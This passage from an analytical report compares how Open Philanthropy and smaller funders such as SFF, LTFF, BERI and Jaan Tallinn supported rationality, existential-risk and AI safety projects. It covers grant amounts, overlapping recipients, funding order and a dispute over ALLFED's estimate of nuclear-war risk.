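The largest of these community grants was $50,000 for Vyacheslav Matyuhin's team, which ran Kocherga, a hub in Moscow. Kocherga was an "anti-cafe", where visitors paid for their time instead of drinks, and about 100 people a week came to its rationality events. The EA Meta Fund, another of the EA Funds, was a slightly better fit for the project but had turned it down.

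Habryka was impressed that Kocherga had largely supported itself for four years. His main worry was that it wanted to become more closely identified with effective altruism, because he had seen other local groups lose some of their interest in careful thinking after doing so. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had funded CFAR in the hope of strengthening people's connections with effective altruism. Still, Habryka hoped the grant would help talented Russians join people working on the long-run future elsewhere.

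Grants within Berkeley are harder to trace. BERI announced a Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative in April 2018, which Salamon managed as a volunteer. According to Timelines Wiki, the announcement included no specific plans. In late 2019 Tallinn gave $50,000 to the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub. The recorded grants to Tyre, Flexman, Kocherga and the Berkeley hub total $150,000, about as much as LTFF gave CFAR in one round.

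### Did the smaller funders replace Open Philanthropy after 2019?

The smaller funders largely paid CFAR's running costs. Excluding BERI's $800,000 for a building, they gave CFAR $684,000 from 2017 to 2019, while Open Philanthropy gave $1 million. In 2020 and 2021 they gave $1,461,000 and Open Philanthropy gave $375,000. Tallinn's $1.2 million arrived in the first half of 2021, around when Open Philanthropy's exit grant would have been running out. It was more than twice the most Open Philanthropy had given CFAR for any single year.

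However, the smaller funders did not react immediately. SFF gave CFAR slightly less in 2020 than in 2019, and LTFF's support had stopped. If the 2018 grant is spread over its two years, the recorded total for CFAR's own work fell from about $910,000 in 2019 to $629,000 in 2020. If the smaller funders had set out to fill the gap, their grants would probably have risen that year.

SFF's growth explains part of the later increase, since its early 2021 round was nearly three times as large as the one before. If CFAR had received the same share as in the previous round, it would have got about $690,000 in early 2021, so roughly $500,000 of the $1.2 million came from its larger share. CFAR may have asked for more because Open Philanthropy was leaving, or the recommenders may have liked it more than their predecessors did.

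BERI and SFF supported LessWrong from early 2018, well before Open Philanthropy stopped funding CFAR. They were not replacing Open Philanthropy here either, since it began funding LessWrong only after they did. Open Philanthropy was still funding SPARC in 2022, so the smaller funders did not need to take over its funding.

The smaller funders may also have made it easier for Open Philanthropy to stop funding CFAR. By 2020 Open Philanthropy could see that BERI, LTFF and SFF had all supported CFAR, and it may have expected Tallinn to keep CFAR going. The smaller funders' money would then have displaced, or "funged" against, the roughly $500,000 a year that Open Philanthropy stopped giving. But if Open Philanthropy would have left anyway, the 2021 grant may have decided whether CFAR could continue at close to its previous size.

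## Which unusual projects did only the smaller funders back?

LessWrong was probably the largest project that the smaller funders supported before 2022 and Open Philanthropy did not. Outside the rationality community, the clearest cases are six groups in SFF's rounds that worked on subjects such as ageing, meditation and cryonics. Together they received $1.54 million, 5.5 per cent of the money in SFF's rounds before 2022. LTFF and BERI also supported many people whom Open Philanthropy may never have considered, though mostly for more familiar work on existential risk.

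Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a grant to any of the six groups before 2022, though one could have gone through a university or a fiscal sponsor.

### Six groups in SFF's rounds

| Group | Subject | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Science | New institutions for research | 2021 | $698,000 |
| Longevity Research Institute | Ageing | Late 2019 | $300,000 |
| Charter Cities Institute | New cities with their own rules | 2019–2021 | $255,000 |
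| European Biostasis Foundation | Cryonics | Late 2021 | $103,000 |
| OAK | Meditation | Late 2019 | $100,000 |
| Leverage Research | Psychology and the history of science | Early 2020 | $80,000 |

The Longevity Research Institute looked for treatments that slow ageing. OAK ("Optimizing Awakening and Kindness") received its grant through the Center for Mindful Learning, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. New Science wanted to create places for basic research outside the university system. The European Biostasis Foundation studied how to preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine could revive them.

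Tallinn provided $1.1 million of this money. SFF's own account supplied $378,000, including all of OAK's grant, and McCaleb gave New Science $51,000.

The six groups' share rises to 6.0 per cent if the total excludes the $2.1 million that went to LTFF for regranting, but it depends much more on what counts as unusual.

| Definition | Amount | Share of SFF's rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The six groups | $1.54m | 5.5% |
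| Adding other projects outside the main fields | $2.52m | 9% |
| Adding the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $3.81m | 14% |
| Adding the Topos Institute | $4.71m | 17% |

The second row includes Emergent Ventures India, which supports talented individuals, and The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford's project on the history of technology. It also includes some groups whose work is hard to judge because the grant list gives only "general support" as the purpose. Three of the larger ones are Expii, the Moonlight Institute and Viento, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists in its early 2021 round. If their grants were for work in the main fields, the second row's share would fall from 9 to 7 per cent.

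The rationality community received much more than these projects did. Adding SFF's grants for CFAR, LessWrong and Lightcone to the last row would bring the share to about a third. But Open Philanthropy had also funded CFAR, so that figure overstates how much went to groups it had not funded.

### Why one recommender liked them

SFF did not publish reasons for individual grants. The best account is *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in the late 2021 round. He did not consider himself an effective altruist, and he worried that the movement's institutions favoured insiders.

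Mowshowitz thought that much academic science had become a routine for producing papers and winning grants. He supported New Science because he hoped it would help people do original research instead. He was less convinced that two other applicants with similar aims, PrivateARPA and the Laboratory for Social Minds at Carnegie Mellon University, could carry out their plans.

The recommenders also discussed whether faster scientific progress was good, since it might bring dangerous AI sooner. They agreed to count it as a benefit, but to discount it for that worry, unless a project would speed up AI in particular. A funder concerned only with AI risk might have discounted the benefit enough to reject New Science.

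Mowshowitz liked the European Biostasis Foundation because it was testing which preservation techniques worked. He also thought people who expected to be revived would care more about the distant future. But he found the applicants in that round weak, and felt he should have been able to find something better to fund. The recommenders had more money than they wanted to give away, which made it easier for a project like this to get a grant.

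The recommender also looked beyond the existing applicants and encouraged Emergent Ventures India to apply, because he was impressed by the economist Tyler Cowen's ability to find promising people and make them more ambitious. Emergent Ventures India received $115,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Mowshowitz decided against supporting the Charter Cities Institute. He wanted to know whether its cities would allow things that rich countries made difficult, such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The institute's staff told him that this was not their aim. He admired their honesty but concluded that the project had little to do with improving the long-run future.

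The institute received nothing in that round. Tallinn then gave it $261,000 in the first half of 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). That was more than SFF's funders had given it in the previous three years combined.

### A dispute about nuclear war

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) drew some of the most detailed criticism of any SFF grantee. Much of its work concerns nuclear war, which could ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. It received $979,000 in late 2021 and $1.29 million from SFF's rounds up to then.

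Some recommenders doubted that ALLFED could make good use of so much money or that its proposals would work. Others thought academics should take over the subject. The most serious complaint was that ALLFED had overestimated the annual risk of nuclear war and had not corrected the figure when someone pointed out the problem. According to Zvi, ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates but had not allowed for the decades without a nuclear war.

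Suppose that two estimates of the annual risk of war, 1 per cent and 5 per cent, initially seem equally plausible, giving an average of 3 per cent. The chance of 50 years without a war is about 61 per cent under the lower estimate and 8 per cent under the higher one. After 50 peaceful years, the lower estimate therefore deserves much more weight, and the weighted average falls to about 1.5 per cent. Halving the risk would also halve the expected benefit of preparing for a war in any given year.

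ALLFED replied that its estimate had already taken history into account. The estimate came from a study that broke accidental nuclear war into a series of steps, including officials taking a false alarm seriously and leaders deciding to launch. If a step had never happened in n opportunities, the study's method gave it an average probability of

1/(n + 2).

For example, if 98 alarms had passed without reaching the next step, the estimated chance that the 99th would reach it was 1 in 100. ALLFED argued that reducing the final figure again would count the same peaceful years twice. It also pointed out that the study covered only accidental war between the United States and Russia. Deliberate attacks, or wars involving China, would add to the risk.

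Mowshowitz later spent several hours on the phone with Dave Denkenberger of ALLFED, which then corrected its estimate. Mowshowitz was satisfied with the correction and did not doubt ALLFED's good faith. The error had made him only moderately less keen on the grant, because by his own calculation ALLFED still seemed well worth funding.

He objected more strongly to the $485,000 grant to the AI Objectives Institute, the only funded group he considered actively harmful. He thought some of its research on making AI do what people want was worthwhile, but opposed the rest of its agenda, which he saw as political. Other recommenders were more worried that the grant would tie AI safety to one political side.

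Mowshowitz would have vetoed the round's endorsement of the institute, but all six recommenders had agreed to give up their vetoes so that the list would be complete. So SFF's process could also fund a contentious project within AI, and critics sometimes objected to a project for reasons other than its oddness.

### Small grants to individuals

SFF's unusual grants were unusual mainly in their subjects. LTFF and BERI more often risked funding people without an established reputation who wanted to work on a familiar problem.

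In November 2018, LTFF gave Ozzie Gooen $20,000 to set up and test a platform for an online community of forecasters. He wanted them to answer questions that would help effective altruist organisations set priorities, such as how many people the careers charity 80,000 Hours would persuade in 2020 to change their career plans. EA Funds explained that Gooen had already built Guesstimate, a tool for calculations with uncertain numbers, and that some managers had discussed the project with him in detail.

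Gooen later founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. SFF reports granting the institute $200,000 in its early 2020 round, ten times LTFF's first grant to Gooen. Without that first grant, he would have had less to show SFF's recommenders, although his earlier work on Guesstimate might have been enough.

LTFF also supported Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety to a general audience. In late 2021, Tallinn gave $130,000 through SFF to AI Safety Camp, another early project, in which people new to the field do research in teams. Both projects needed a funder willing to support something small and informal, though their subjects were not unusual.

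The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many small, unusual grants. Its reports for April 2019, August 2019, September 2020, May 2021 and July 2021 cover about 90 grants averaging just under $50,000, including 21 from the April 2019 round. Most were for work on existential risk, so LTFF's main contribution was its choice of recipients.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) ran a grant competition on a similar scale in 2018. It hoped that some grantees would cut back on their jobs to work on existential risk, and that others would use their free time. According to Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, a summary on a website for grant seekers, 18 of 55 applicants received a total of $799,465. Grants ranged from $1,900 to $150,000 and averaged about $44,000.

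The three committee members together spent about 77 hours on the round, or 1.4 hours per application. For comparison, Daniel Dewey alone had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy. With so little time for each of these smaller grants, the committee had to rely heavily on references and past work.

Applicants also needed to show a commitment to "long-term futurist causes", which favoured people already known for such work. Grantable's summary lists fairly conventional subjects, such as AI alignment and policy, alongside platforms for making predictions about existential risk. The oddest subject was circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what they feel towards each other at that moment. The summary is second-hand and does not name the 2018 recipients, so it cannot show whether Open Philanthropy funded the same people.

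SFF's lists may also leave out some grants to individuals from its sister body, which EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* describes as formally separate.

### Why didn't Open Philanthropy fund them?

A project may be missing from Open Philanthropy's database because Open Philanthropy turned it down, its field was outside the programmes, the grant was too small to justify the staff time, or nobody applied. The database lists only the grants Open Philanthropy made, so a project's absence alone does not show which reason applies.

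For most of the six groups, the most likely reason Open Philanthropy did not fund them is the field they worked in. Meditation, cryonics and charter cities did not fit its programmes for AI risk or community building, and Leverage's research did not fit them well.

New Science and the Longevity Research Institute are less clear examples, because Open Philanthropy also funded scientific research. Its science staff might have been interested in a project on ageing even if nobody working on existential risk wanted to fund it. Open Philanthropy later added an "Abundance & Growth" programme, which might also have suited New Science or the Charter Cities Institute better. But the existence of these programmes doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have made these grants.

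Moskovitz's later giving also suggests that he did not object to research on ageing. In SFF's 2026 round, he gave $1,168,000 to the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation. Tallinn gave it $1,000, with up to $189,000 more if it raised money elsewhere, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the same round, Tallinn alone gave $250,000 to Pronomos Capital Management, mainly for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions, which are similar to charter cities. These grants were made years later and under a different process, so they are weak evidence about what Open Philanthropy would have done in 2019.

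The size of the grants does not explain why the six groups are missing. Each received more than $50,000 every time it appeared in an SFF round, and Open Philanthropy could handle grants of that size. Good Ventures lists two $50,000 grants from April 2018, one for farm animal welfare and the other for criminal justice reform. It also lists a $100,000 grant to Stanford University in July 2018 for research on the security of machine learning. SFF gave OAK the same amount the next year, so the funders differed in what they wanted to support.

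Size better explains why the smaller grants came from LTFF and BERI. A $10,000 grant can take nearly as much work to investigate and process as a $100,000 one. But Open Philanthropy had some ways around this problem. It gave CEA $5 million for a new discretionary fund in March 2018 and put $49,676 into effective altruism scholarships in September 2019. If the CEA fund paid individuals, Open Philanthropy's database would show only the grant to CEA. Some people who seem to have depended on the smaller funders could therefore have received Open Philanthropy's money indirectly.

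Many of the individuals may never have asked Open Philanthropy for money. LTFF and SFF held open application rounds, while an Open Philanthropy grant usually began with a staff member looking into an organisation. New Science and the European Biostasis Foundation may not have asked either. Both first appear in SFF's lists in 2021, so Open Philanthropy may have had little time to consider them before 2022. Emergent Ventures India applied to SFF only because Mowshowitz thought of it.

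There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy turned down any of the six. Leverage may be the hardest case to explain, since neither SFF nor Open Philanthropy published an assessment of it. Bergal and colleagues warned readers not to treat a rejection by LTFF as a sign that Open Philanthropy would also reject the project. Open Philanthropy's silence about a project is even weaker evidence that it judged the project negatively, because it may never have considered it.

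### What only Open Philanthropy paid for

The smaller funders also left gaps, mostly because they had much less money. Open Philanthropy's $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology was about twice the total of all SFF's rounds before 2022. SFF gave its largest policy grantee, the British organisation Alpenglow, $1.9 million over its two rounds in 2021, which was enough to support a small team but not to create a large research centre.

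Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI was about 20 times as much as SFF's six unusual groups received together. A large charitable grant to an AI laboratory was also an unusual choice, so Open Philanthropy was willing to make strange bets, but it made this one within its AI programme, where it already had staff and a strategy.

The difference is less clear-cut for university centres, which both Open Philanthropy and the smaller funders supported. Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Humanity Institute's central research through grants such as *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported particular parts of the institute or services for its staff, including $495,000 in 2021 for BERI's work with the institute and $248,000 in late 2020 for a programme that trained new researchers. But SFF also lists $779,000 from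 Tallinn in late 2020 for general support of CHAI.

Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students in groups. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* puts the cost of the first class at about $1,245,000 over five years. That was slightly more than SFF's largest grant to a single project before 2022, $1,218,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk. LTFF funded some doctoral students too, including Amon Elders, who received $250,000, but five grants of that size would have equaled most of its 2020 spending.

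## When they backed the same recipients, who came first?

Open Philanthropy usually came first, at least among the larger organisations. SFF's rounds from 2019 to 2021 supported 53 recipients, not counting two funds that passed the money on to others. At least nine of the 53 already had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and those nine received 37 per cent of the money. The smaller funders came first for LessWrong and possibly for a few young groups.

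### Counting the overlap

The count below uses the grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's homepage, so it omits Tallinn's extra $1.09 million from late 2019. It also omits grants to LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which regranted the money. Each grant counts towards the project that spent it.

| Open Philanthropy's first grant | Recipients | Share of recipients | SFF-round money | Share of money |
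|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFF's | 9 | 17% | $8.7m | 37% |
| After SFF's | 2 | 4% | $2.8m | 12% |
| Order unclear | 4 | 8% | $2.0m | 8% |
| None identified | 38 | 72% | $10.3m | 43% |

The nine in the first row are MIRI, CFAR, 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, Ought, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The second row has LessWrong (counted together with Lightcone) and AI Safety Support, which helped people start working in the field. The unclear cases are David Krueger's group at Cambridge, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, AI Impacts and the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

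At most 38 of the 53 recipients, those in the last row, never had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The true number is probably lower, because some may have received one under an earlier name or through a sponsor. Grants to well-known organisations are also easier to find, which makes the first row look larger relative to the last. The figures are more reliable for the 15 recipients known to have had money from both sides. Open Philanthropy funded at least nine of them first, and those nine received about 65 per cent of what SFF's rounds gave the 15.

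Most of the groups that SFF's funders supported had no known Open Philanthropy grant, but more than a third of the funders' money went to groups that Open Philanthropy had already funded. The two measures differ because SFF made many small grants. Thirteen of the 38 recipients in the last row got less than $100,000 each over the whole period, and $481,000 in total. Each of the nine in the first row got at least $500,000.

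The treatment of fiscal sponsors matters even more. CFAR received the money for LessWrong, MIRI for AI Impacts and CEA for Alpenglow, and Open Philanthropy had already funded all three charities. If these grants counted as grants to the charities, Open Philanthropy would have come first for 58 per cent of the money instead of 37 per cent, although it had not necessarily considered any of the three projects.

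Andrew Critch's $898,000 is counted separately from CHAI, where he worked, because SFF's grant named him. Including it under CHAI would raise the 37 per cent to 41.

### The first grants side by side

The table gives each funder's first known grant to nine shared recipients. "By" before a date means there may have been an earlier grant, and a dash means no grant has been identified. SFF's dates are those of its rounds, and its amounts come from the homepage list.

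| Recipient | Open Philanthropy | LTFF | SFF rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015, $1,186,000 | – | 2019 (first round), $130,000 |
| CHAI | By July 2017, $403,890 through BERI | By September 2020 | Late 2020, $779,000 |
| Ought | May 2018, $525,000 | November 2018, $10,000 | Late 2019, $100,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | July 2019, $1,000,000 to its parent | – | Late 2021, $1,218,000 |
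| Centre for the Governance of AI | May 2020, $450,000 | Mid-2021 | Early 2021, $270,000 |
| David Krueger's group | April 2021, $250,000 | February 2021, up to $200,000 | Early 2021, $1,000,000 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | By April 2022, $1,008,127 | Early 2021, $60,000 | Late 2020, $125,000 |
| AI Impacts | By June 2022, $364,893 | By September 2020, $75,000 | Late 2019, $70,000 |
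| AI Safety Support | April 2022, $42,000 | – | Early 2021, $200,000 |

### Where Open Philanthropy came first

The Future of Life Institute is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy giving first, but one of the least informative about who influenced whom. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to the institute, worth $1.9 million in total. It made the first and largest four years before SFF existed and two years before BERI gave the institute $100,000. But Tallinn had co-founded the institute, so he did not need Open Philanthropy's example to decide that it was worth supporting. In 2020, SFF's rounds gave the institute $510,000, compared with $176,000 from Open Philanthropy.

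The two sides funded overlapping work at CHAI over several years. After its July 2017 grant to BERI, Open Philanthropy gave it more support in January 2019, and then $705,000 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy, the $705,000 included one year of funding for machine learning researchers BERI had hired and two years of support for CHAI.

Tallinn's $779,000 for CHAI came in late 2020. CHAI (2020) put the donation at $799,000, so one of the two records may contain an error. CHAI also said that another $247,000, which SFF lists as general support for BERI, was for BERI's work with CHAI. SFF's funders therefore gave CHAI just over $1 million in one round, and the count above includes both sums. They gave another $498,000 for BERI's work with CHAI a year later, and Open Philanthropy added $1.1 million for the same collaboration in February 2022. Neither funder seems to have treated the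 other's support as a reason to stop giving.

Ought's record is easier to interpret because two of its funders gave reasons. Good Ventures dates Open Philanthropy's first grant to May 2018, when Ought was a new organisation. Ought wanted to study how people and AI systems could break a hard question into smaller ones and still produce an answer that served human interests. Open Philanthropy thought this kind of research important and neglected. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020), which reproduces the earlier write-ups, gives another reason: Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was excited by the plan, "and we trust his judgement".

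Open Philanthropy was the first of the four funders to support Ought, but it relied partly on the opinion of Christiano, who was making his own grant to Ought at the same time. Together, the two grants were meant to let Ought hire up to three people and to support its work for one to three years.

LTFF followed six months later with $10,000 for Ought. Its managers gave their own reasons for liking the work: they found the approach "interesting and worth trying" and thought the team was strong. According to EA Funds, they also wanted to show other applicants what sort of organisation LTFF was likely to fund. The grant was small because Ought already had money, much of it from Open Philanthropy, and the managers believed it was having more trouble finding staff than funding.

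SFF gave Ought $100,000 in late 2019. Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million over two years that November and another $1,593,333 in 2020. Its effective altruism committee set the second amount. Tallinn gave $542,000 in late 2021, about when the two-year grant would have been ending. He seems to have stepped in as the earlier money ran out, though the 2020 grant may have lasted longer. Over the whole period, Open Philanthropy gave Ought $3.1 million, nearly five times as much as SFF's rounds.

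Open Philanthropy supported the Center on Long-Term Risk before Tallinn made his large grant in late 2021. The center was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had received its two-year grant from Open Philanthropy in July 2019. Open Philanthropy shared the foundation's wish to prevent suffering, but it worried that speculative work focused on suffering could do harm if communicated carelessly, and it admitted that it had "felt ambivalent" about the foundation's record. One main purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

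SFF gave its money as general support and is not known to have asked for any such change. Tallinn's grant came a few months after Open Philanthropy's two years of support would have ended. If it was meant to last one year, it was about twice as large per year as Open Philanthropy's. A funder simply copying Open Philanthropy would probably have been more cautious, since Open Philanthropy had published its reservations.

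Open Philanthropy also preceded SFF at the Centre for the Governance of AI, by less than a year. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* (2020) describes a $450,000 grant, paid through BERI, to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher as visitors. In early 2021, SFF's funders gave $270,000, also through BERI, to support Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart. Open Philanthropy did not name its visitors, but they may have been the same people. If so, SFF was extending an arrangement Open Philanthropy had started.

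Both funders then gave the centre more. SFF's second grant was $591,000. For its second listed grant to the centre, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. Both grants went through CEA.

### Where the smaller funders may have led

David Krueger had just joined the Cambridge faculty when he asked LTFF for money. *David Krueger* (2021), a page about the grant, dates the award to 15 February 2021, two months before Open Philanthropy's first known support. LTFF therefore came first, though perhaps not early enough to have influenced Open Philanthropy, whose investigator, Daniel Dewey, may already have been looking at Krueger's group in February.

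Anyone who studied Krueger's work could have found the reasons for the LTFF grant. Adam Gleave, who explained the grant in the fund's report, thought CHAI was the only academic laboratory with a critical mass of people doing technical AI safety research. He thought another at a leading university would give students somewhere to work on safety and could attract researchers with no connection to effective altruism. He estimated that its graduates would save six months to a year of catching up.

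Krueger's needs were also urgent. His job offer had come after many scholarship deadlines, so prospective students could not apply for most of the usual funding that year. His new department had only about two graphics processors (the chips used to train AI systems) per student. Gleave confirmed the shortage with a student there and looked through a list of people hoping to join Krueger's group.

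Tallinn's $1 million and Open Philanthropy's $250,000 came in the same half-year, and it is unclear which came first. SFF had its own reasons to know of Krueger, who had written a long research agenda on existential safety with Critch. It had also agreed to share the cost with LTFF, so the two funds had discussed the grant before SFF's recommendation came out.

The grants differed most in size. Open Philanthropy spread its $250,000 over four years, or $62,500 a year. That might pay for one student or some computing, whereas Tallinn's grant could support much of a small group. The smaller funders were therefore the group's main early backers by amount, even if Open Philanthropy decided independently at about the same time. Open Philanthropy dates its support to April 2021 in a later write-up of a small grant to one of Krueger's collaborators.

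The smaller funders more likely came first in the case of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which encouraged students and academics to work on these risks. SFF gave it $125,000 in late 2020 and $347,000 in early 2021, and LTFF gave $60,000. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,008,127 for MATS, a programme connected with the initiative that trained new AI safety researchers. It gave MATS about $4 million more that autumn, through BERI and two other organisations.

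If Open Philanthropy made its first grant in April, it put about nine times as much into this one programme in 2022 as the smaller funders had given the whole initiative. But the April grant's title includes "(2022)", which Open Philanthropy often added when it had made a grant in an earlier year, so it may well have supported MATS or another part of the initiative in 2021.

Open Philanthropy had also helped to build BERI, which handled much of this money. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support* (2020) describes its $150,000 grant to BERI in January 2020 to help BERI establish new collaborations. In early 2021, SFF's funders gave $879,000 for BERI's collaborations with the Stanford initiative, the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Open Philanthropy did not select these partners through its grant, but the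 grant paid for some of the capacity that let BERI work with them.

AI Safety Support received $200,000 from Tallinn in early 2021, more than a year before its first identified grant from Open Philanthropy. But neither of Open Philanthropy's two grants to it in 2022 was for general support: $42,000 was for research on trends in machine learning and $1,538,000 was for MATS. Open Philanthropy may therefore have been funding other people's projects through AI Safety Support rather than endorsing the organisation Tallinn had funded. If so, a strict reading of the classing rule would move AI Safety Support to the row with no identified grant.

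AI Impacts had support from SFF and LTFF by 2020. Open Philanthropy gave it $364,893 in June 2022, but any earlier grant could have gone through MIRI, its fiscal sponsor, so the date doesn't show which funder found the group first. The same problem affects Rethink Priorities, which got $57,000 from Tallinn in late 2020 and $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in March 2022, in a grant for AI governance research whose title also ends in "(2022)".

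LTFF sometimes funded a project first, and SFF then gave it a larger grant. LTFF gave AI Safety Camp $85,000 in early 2021, and Tallinn gave it $130,000 later that year. The Legal Priorities Project, which did legal research on the long-term future, got $135,000 from LTFF and $265,000 from Tallinn within a few months. But SFF funded AI Impacts, the Stanford initiative and Rethink Priorities before LTFF did, so LTFF was not generally finding projects for SFF.

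### Copying, shared evidence and filled gaps

A funder may support a project after another funder has for at least three reasons, which leave different traces. It may take the first grant as evidence that the project is good. It may reach the same conclusion from the same facts, in which case the two grants are likely to fall close together, in either order, soon after something changes. Or it may notice that the first grant is about to end or doesn't cover something the project needs.

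Krueger's case looks most like funders responding to the same evidence. Three funders supported him within about half a year of his appointment, and LTFF based its decision on his publications and his students' prospects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's case looks more like a funder filling a gap, because SFF's grant came soon after the earlier grant would have ended. The dates do not rule out copying in either case. A funder that copied another could still write down good reasons afterwards, and SFF did not publish reasons for individual grants.

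Award dates can also put decisions in the wrong order. A funder with a fixed application round may decide in March and announce in June, while another pays in April after a year of discussion. Gaps of a few months, such as the one between LTFF's and Open Philanthropy's grants to Krueger, are therefore very weak evidence of who decided first. A gap of several years is better evidence of who knew whom, but by then the project has usually produced work that the later funder can judge for itself.

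Grantmakers' own statements are better evidence. Open Philanthropy said it relied on Christiano's judgement of Ought, and Nick Beckstead used Open Philanthropy's write-ups to explain LTFF's large grants in 2018. Both statements concern people in Open Philanthropy's circle. There is no comparable statement that SFF's recommenders supported any of these nine recipients because Open Philanthropy had.

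Open Philanthropy sometimes tied its decisions to what other donors gave. In 2017 it told 80,000 Hours to expect another grant the next year, equal to the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, and an amount that depended on how much 80,000 Hours needed. Open Philanthropy then recommended $510,000.

Under this rule, other donors' money could raise or lower Open Philanthropy's grant. Suppose 80,000 Hours had raised $400,000 elsewhere and needed $900,000. Open Philanthropy would have given $400,000, and one more outside dollar would have brought in another dollar from Open Philanthropy. If 80,000 Hours had raised $900,000 and still needed $400,000, an extra outside dollar would probably have reduced Open Philanthropy's grant by a dollar. It is unclear which limit produced the $510,000, and therefore what effect other donors had.

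In explaining LTFF's grant for Amon Elders's doctorate, Gleave wrote that most of the students he would want to support could easily get money elsewhere. LTFF's applicants would therefore include an unusually large share of people whom other funders had rejected. He treated a lack of other funding as a mild warning about an applicant rather than a sign that LTFF had found someone others had overlooked.

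Gleave then asked why Elders lacked other funding. Elders was ineligible for most scholarships, partly because he was not a British citizen, and he had offers from Oxford, Cambridge and three other universities, so Gleave discounted the warning.

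## Did the smaller funders add independent money and judgement?

Open Philanthropy supplied very little of the money that the smaller funders gave away before 2022, while Tallinn supplied well over half. The funders' judgement was less independent than their money. A single Open Philanthropy employee ran LTFF until the summer of 2018, and LTFF's chair joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021. LTFF also shared two managers with SFF.

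### LTFF under Nick Beckstead

Nick Beckstead, LTFF's first manager, ran the fund while working at Open Philanthropy. The plan was for him to make grants he wanted to make but couldn't make there, without spending much more time on grantmaking.

In his statement on leaving the Long-Term Future Fund, Beckstead wrote that he had found fewer such grants than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's funding in these areas had grown quickly. The main thing he had wanted to do at Open Philanthropy but couldn't was make some of its grants larger. LTFF's July 2018 payout partly did this. Besides MIRI and CFAR, the other recipients were CEA ($162,537) and 80,000 Hours ($91,450).

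Open Philanthropy had already funded four of the five recipients Beckstead chose for LTFF, and it soon gave a grant to the fifth, BERI. So donors who gave to LTFF in those years to reach projects that Open Philanthropy had missed were disappointed. Still, Beckstead's decisions differed somewhat from Open Philanthropy's, since he thought the field's main organisations should get more than Open Philanthropy was giving them.

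LTFF also got little of his attention. It made no grants between March 2017 and July 2018. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), a forum post from that July, criticised the lack of grants and news from the two funds he managed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant I-e-d3NKCC*, a copy of an Open Philanthropy record, he was the investigator for about $12.3 million in awards to the Future of Humanity Institute dated the same month. That was 13 times LTFF's July payout, which helps explain why he thought his time was better spent at Open Philanthropy. He also noted that BERI and another small programme had more time for the work.

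CEA had assumed that managers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell would easily find good grants that their employers were reluctant to make. When CEA announced his departure, it admitted that this had not always happened. It had also become more worried about how relying only on managers from those two organisations affected the diversity of viewpoints behind the field's funding.

### What changed after he left

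The new team gave a much smaller share of LTFF's money to organisations that Open Philanthropy had already funded. Under Beckstead the share had been 98 per cent. Between November 2018 and the end of 2020, LTFF gave about $3.3 million, and at least $575,000 of that, or 17 per cent, went to such organisations: MIRI, CFAR, Ought, 80,000 Hours and CHAI. The new team's share would rise to 23 per cent if it included AI Impacts, Rethink Priorities and the Center for Election Science, which may also have had earlier Open Philanthropy grants.

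These figures probably understate the overlap a little, because most of the new team's grants went to individuals, whom Open Philanthropy's records often don't name. But unrecorded grants are unlikely to explain a fall of 75 percentage points. The new managers had more time for LTFF and no other large budget to spend, roughly what Beckstead had hoped for in his successors.

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy later gave this reading some support. In a 2023 EA Funds announcement, she wrote that LTFF and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure had "historically supported projects we often thought seemed valuable but didn't encounter ourselves". On her account, LTFF's managers differed from Open Philanthropy more in which projects they came across than in what they valued.

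### Toner, Bergal and the later links to Open Philanthropy

Helen Toner, one of the new managers, had been a research analyst at Open Philanthropy before she joined LTFF. From 2019 her main employer was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had paid to set up and which depended on its funding. She shared LTFF's decisions with the other managers, of whom there were four until one manager left in mid-2019.

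Asya Bergal had a closer link to Open Philanthropy, where she had done research before LTFF took her on in the summer of 2020. She became LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's staff that April, so she held both positions for about nine months of the period compared here. EA Funds said that she did her LTFF work as a volunteer. In the report for July 2021 that she wrote with colleagues, Bergal explained six of the 18 grants, worth about $429,000 out of $982,469, and said that the views were her own and not her employer's.

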